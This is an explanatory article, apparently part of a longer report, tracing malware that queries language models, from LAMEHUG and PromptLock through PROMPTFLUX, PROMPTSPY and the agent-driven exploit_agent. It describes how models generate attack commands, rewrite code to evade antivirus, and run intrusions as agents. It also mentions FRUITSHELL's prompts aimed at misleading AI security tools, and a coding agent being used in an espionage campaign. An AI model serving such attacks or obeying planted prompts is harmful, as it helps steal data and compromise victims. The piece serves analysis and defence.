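PromptLock is a weaker candidate for the first malware of this kind. It is a proof of concept by researchers at New York University, though the security company ESET initially took it for an active threat, according to NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection*. PromptLock is ransomware with a set of fixed prompts, one for each stage of an attack. A model answers them with scripts in the programming language Lua, which PromptLock runs in memory, as SonicWall describes. OpenAI released the model, the open-weight gpt-oss:20b, in August 2025, so PromptLock in this form is newer than LAMEHUG.

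PromptLock improves on LAMEHUG in one respect. It reaches its model through an interface compatible with Ollama, a program for running models on one's own hardware, so an attacker could use it without depending on an AI company's service. PromptLock does not include a model, and one must still be installed somewhere it can reach. Recorded Future knows of no malware that includes its own model.

LAMEHUG still appears to be the first malware to query a language model in a live operation. It was emailed to Ukrainian officials, while nobody has found evidence that MalTerminal or PromptLock reached a victim. The claim is provisional, because MalTerminal went unnoticed for nearly two years and an earlier attack could also have been missed.

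News coverage stretched Google's claim further. Axios described the findings as the first known case of hackers using "AI-powered malware" in a real attack. That is false if the phrase includes malware written with AI help, because the probably AI-assisted FunkSec ransomware, which Unit 42 found on its customers' computers, is older. Its author built all seven versions in the first six days of January 2025.

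### Google's November 2025 report

Google listed LAMEHUG, under its own name PROMPTSTEAL, as one of five malware families with "novel AI capabilities" that it had detected in 2025:

| Malware | Purpose | Role of AI | Google's status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRUITSHELL | Give an attacker remote control of a computer | None in the attack itself; it contains prompts meant to mislead AI security tools | Observed in operations |
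| PROMPTFLUX | Install itself behind a decoy and spread to other drives | Gemini rewrites the malware's code | Experimental |
| PROMPTLOCK | Steal and encrypt files on Windows and Linux | A model writes the scripts | Experimental |
| PROMPTSTEAL (LAMEHUG) | Steal documents and system information | Qwen writes Windows commands | Observed in operations |
| QUIETVAULT | Steal developers' login tokens | AI tools already on the victim's computer search for more secrets | Observed in operations |

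Of the three families in live use, only LAMEHUG and QUIETVAULT got a model to do something for the attacker. QUIETVAULT is arguably the cleverer, because it used AI tools that the victim had already installed, so its developers presumably didn't need a stock of access tokens. Recorded Future identifies it with malicious versions of Nx, a widely used software package, and dates it to late 2025, so it does not displace LAMEHUG as the first.

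PROMPTFLUX attracted the most attention, although Google found no sign that anyone had used it against a victim. Unlike LAMEHUG, which requested commands and left its own file unchanged, PROMPTFLUX was meant to request a new version of itself that antivirus software looking for the old file would not recognise. Its "Thinking Robot" component used an API key in the file to periodically ask Gemini for code that would evade antivirus software, and saved the replies in a log.

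One version of PROMPTFLUX went further and told Gemini to act as an "expert VBScript obfuscator" and rewrite the whole program every hour. Each rewrite had to keep the API key, the decoy and the instructions for the next rewrite. This is much harder than listing Windows commands, as LAMEHUG's model did. A mistake in PROMPTFLUX's code could stop every later generation from working, while a mistake by LAMEHUG's model might cause the attackers to miss some documents.

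Google's summary blurs this difference because it names PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL together and then describes "these tools" as generating malicious scripts and obfuscating their own code. A reader could easily but wrongly conclude that LAMEHUG, the malware APT28 used against Ukraine, rewrote itself.

### Did Google overstate the threat?

The security researcher Marcus Hutchins thought companies were "overblowing the significance of AI slop malware", as The Hacker News (2025) reported. His objections were about PROMPTFLUX:

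- The prompt assumed that Gemini knew how to evade antivirus software, which he said it did not.
- Nothing ensured that a new version would differ from the last one.
- Nothing checked that the new version would work.
- The author had disabled the function that was supposed to install the update.

These are good objections to PROMPTFLUX as it stood. Google itself had reported the disabled function and said the malware could not compromise a victim's computer or network. But Google took the unfinished code as an early sign of how attackers would use AI, while Hutchins saw a bad idea that its author had not got working.

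*AI Autopsy* (O'Flaherty, 2025) reports the views of other sceptics. Tony Gee of the consultancy 3B Data Security called the discoveries "pretty minor" and pointed out that attackers still shut down large companies for months by phoning a help desk to request a password reset. David Sancho of the security company Trend Micro argued that malware relying on an outside AI service has more ways to fail. He added that Google had already disabled the keys, making new infections ineffective. Sancho described all the samples as calling Gemini, but LAMEHUG did not, so his point about the keys does not apply to it.

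Martin Kraemer of KnowBe4, which sells security training, expected PromptLock and QUIETVAULT to have little or no effect on defenders. He noted that more than a third of leading scanners on VirusTotal detected PromptLock, but this is rather weak reassurance because as many as two thirds missed it.

Google was more cautious than much of the coverage. It called the malware "still nascent" and some of the techniques "experimental". Its chief analyst, John Hultquist, told O'Flaherty that most of it was experimental but "a step forward from hypothetical", and his colleague Billy Leonard told Axios that the sky was not falling. So Google and the sceptics agreed on most of the facts. The sceptics' best technical arguments also concern PROMPTFLUX, which nobody had used in an attack, and do not affect the narrower claim about LAMEHUG.

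### Using AI before the attack

Attackers can also use a model to write code in advance, which they then test and send out as an ordinary program that does not query a model. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in May 2026 that hackers linked to Russia had done this against Ukrainian organisations with two malware families, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM. Both contain large amounts of harmless filler that a model had written to hide the malicious parts.

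Comments in CANFAIL's filler code say that certain blocks are not used. Google infers that the attackers had asked the model for inert code and that the model added the comments. LONGSTREAM, which downloads other malware, checks 32 times whether the computer is set to daylight saving time. The checks do nothing for the attack, but they make the program look more like a routine administrative script.

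This approach avoids most of LAMEHUG's weaknesses. CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM do not need AI access tokens to produce their filler, and no AI company can disable the filler after the malware is released. The attackers can also discard a bad reply before it reaches a victim, although CANFAIL's developers evidently did not check carefully, since they left the comments in.

### Using AI while the malware runs

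LAMEHUG's closest successor is HONESTCUE, which Google first saw in September 2025 and described in February 2026. HONESTCUE sends Gemini a fixed prompt and receives C# source code. It compiles the code in memory, without saving the program to disk, and the program then downloads and runs another piece of malware.

HONESTCUE's prompts, like LAMEHUG's, look innocent. One asks for a program that downloads a file from a web address and opens it, which many legitimate installers do. Another asks only for a program that prints a greeting, presumably as a test. The requested code is short enough that the malware could have included it from the start. Google Threat Intelligence Group thinks HONESTCUE came from one person or a small group with limited skills who were still trying out the idea.

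In the same report, Google wrote that it had not yet seen government-backed hackers achieve "breakthrough capabilities" with AI. It had found them using Gemini mainly for research, phishing and coding. The report came out seven months after the LAMEHUG emails, so Google evidently did not consider it a breakthrough for malware to get its commands from a model.

PROMPTSPY, malware for Android phones that ESET discovered, made fuller use of a model. Google's May report explains how it works:

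1. The malware converts what is on the phone's screen into text, including the position of each button.
2. It sends this to Gemini with a goal, such as keeping the malicious app open.
3. Gemini replies with an action and a position on the screen.
4. The malware taps or swipes there as if it were the phone's owner.

The model therefore receives information about the victim's device, which LAMEHUG never gave Qwen. Phones differ in layout and language, so a fixed list of taps that works on one may fail on another. The attackers could not easily have prepared the model's output in advance.

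PROMPTSPY can also keep working after a key is cancelled, because its operators can send it a new Gemini key or server address while it is running. LAMEHUG's operators had to rely on the tokens already in the file. Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind PROMPTSPY, and found no apps containing the malware in its official store.

### Agents that direct the attack

To complete a task, an AI agent repeatedly takes an action, looks at the result and decides what to do next. PROMPTSPY does this on a single phone. Other attackers have used agents to run much larger parts of an operation.

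In November 2025, Anthropic reported an early case in which Chinese state hackers used its coding agent, Claude Code, for several stages of an espionage campaign. Recorded Future places that case one level above LAMEHUG on its five-level scale, but notes that critics disputed how autonomous the campaign was, because people still made some of the decisions.

By September 2026, Google was describing faster operations. In one, a financially motivated attacker used several agents to build and launch a large campaign to steal login details in less than six hours, according to CyberInsider. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that the attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems and used them to plan and run the campaign.

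Two months later, Google reported what it believes is the first cyberattack that AI carried out from start to finish. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes the system, which Google calls exploit_agent. Its agents watch for security updates to widely used software and compare the code before and after each update, which often reveals the flaw that was fixed. They then write an attack for that flaw and run it against websites that may not have installed the update. Data on the attackers' server suggested that the targets were French media, entertainment and education sites.

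Google again describes only what it has "identified", so an earlier case may exist. People still built exploit_agent and gave it access to AI models, even if nobody directed its intrusions. Such tools are fast, but Google found that they leave conspicuous traces.

Otto also reports that Google counted 22 zero-days (flaws that attackers exploit before the software's maker knows about them) in August 2026, up from an average of eight a month in 2025. The increase may reflect attackers' use of AI to find flaws, but it is not evidence about exploit_agent, which works from flaws that the maker has already fixed.

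LAMEHUG used AI while running, but it was not an agent. The models in exploit_agent identify what each update fixed, write an attack and run it, whereas Qwen only answered two fixed prompts and never received the results. In that respect, LAMEHUG was closer to a program with built-in commands.

### Has APT28 used such malware again?

None of these later findings shows APT28 again using malware that queries an LLM. Google's February 2026 report does not mention the group. Google linked CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM to Russia without naming a group, and neither queries a model to produce its filler. Google tied exploit_agent only to Russian speakers, based on comments in the code, and many Russian-speaking criminals have no connection to the Russian government.

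In November 2025 Google mentioned new LAMEHUG samples, which is the nearest thing to evidence of further use, but the samples may be no newer than the July emails. Google's silence since then is only weak evidence that APT28 has stopped. Google can see when hackers misuse Gemini, but LAMEHUG used Qwen on other companies' computers, so Google would need to find a new sample or hear from a victim to learn of further use.
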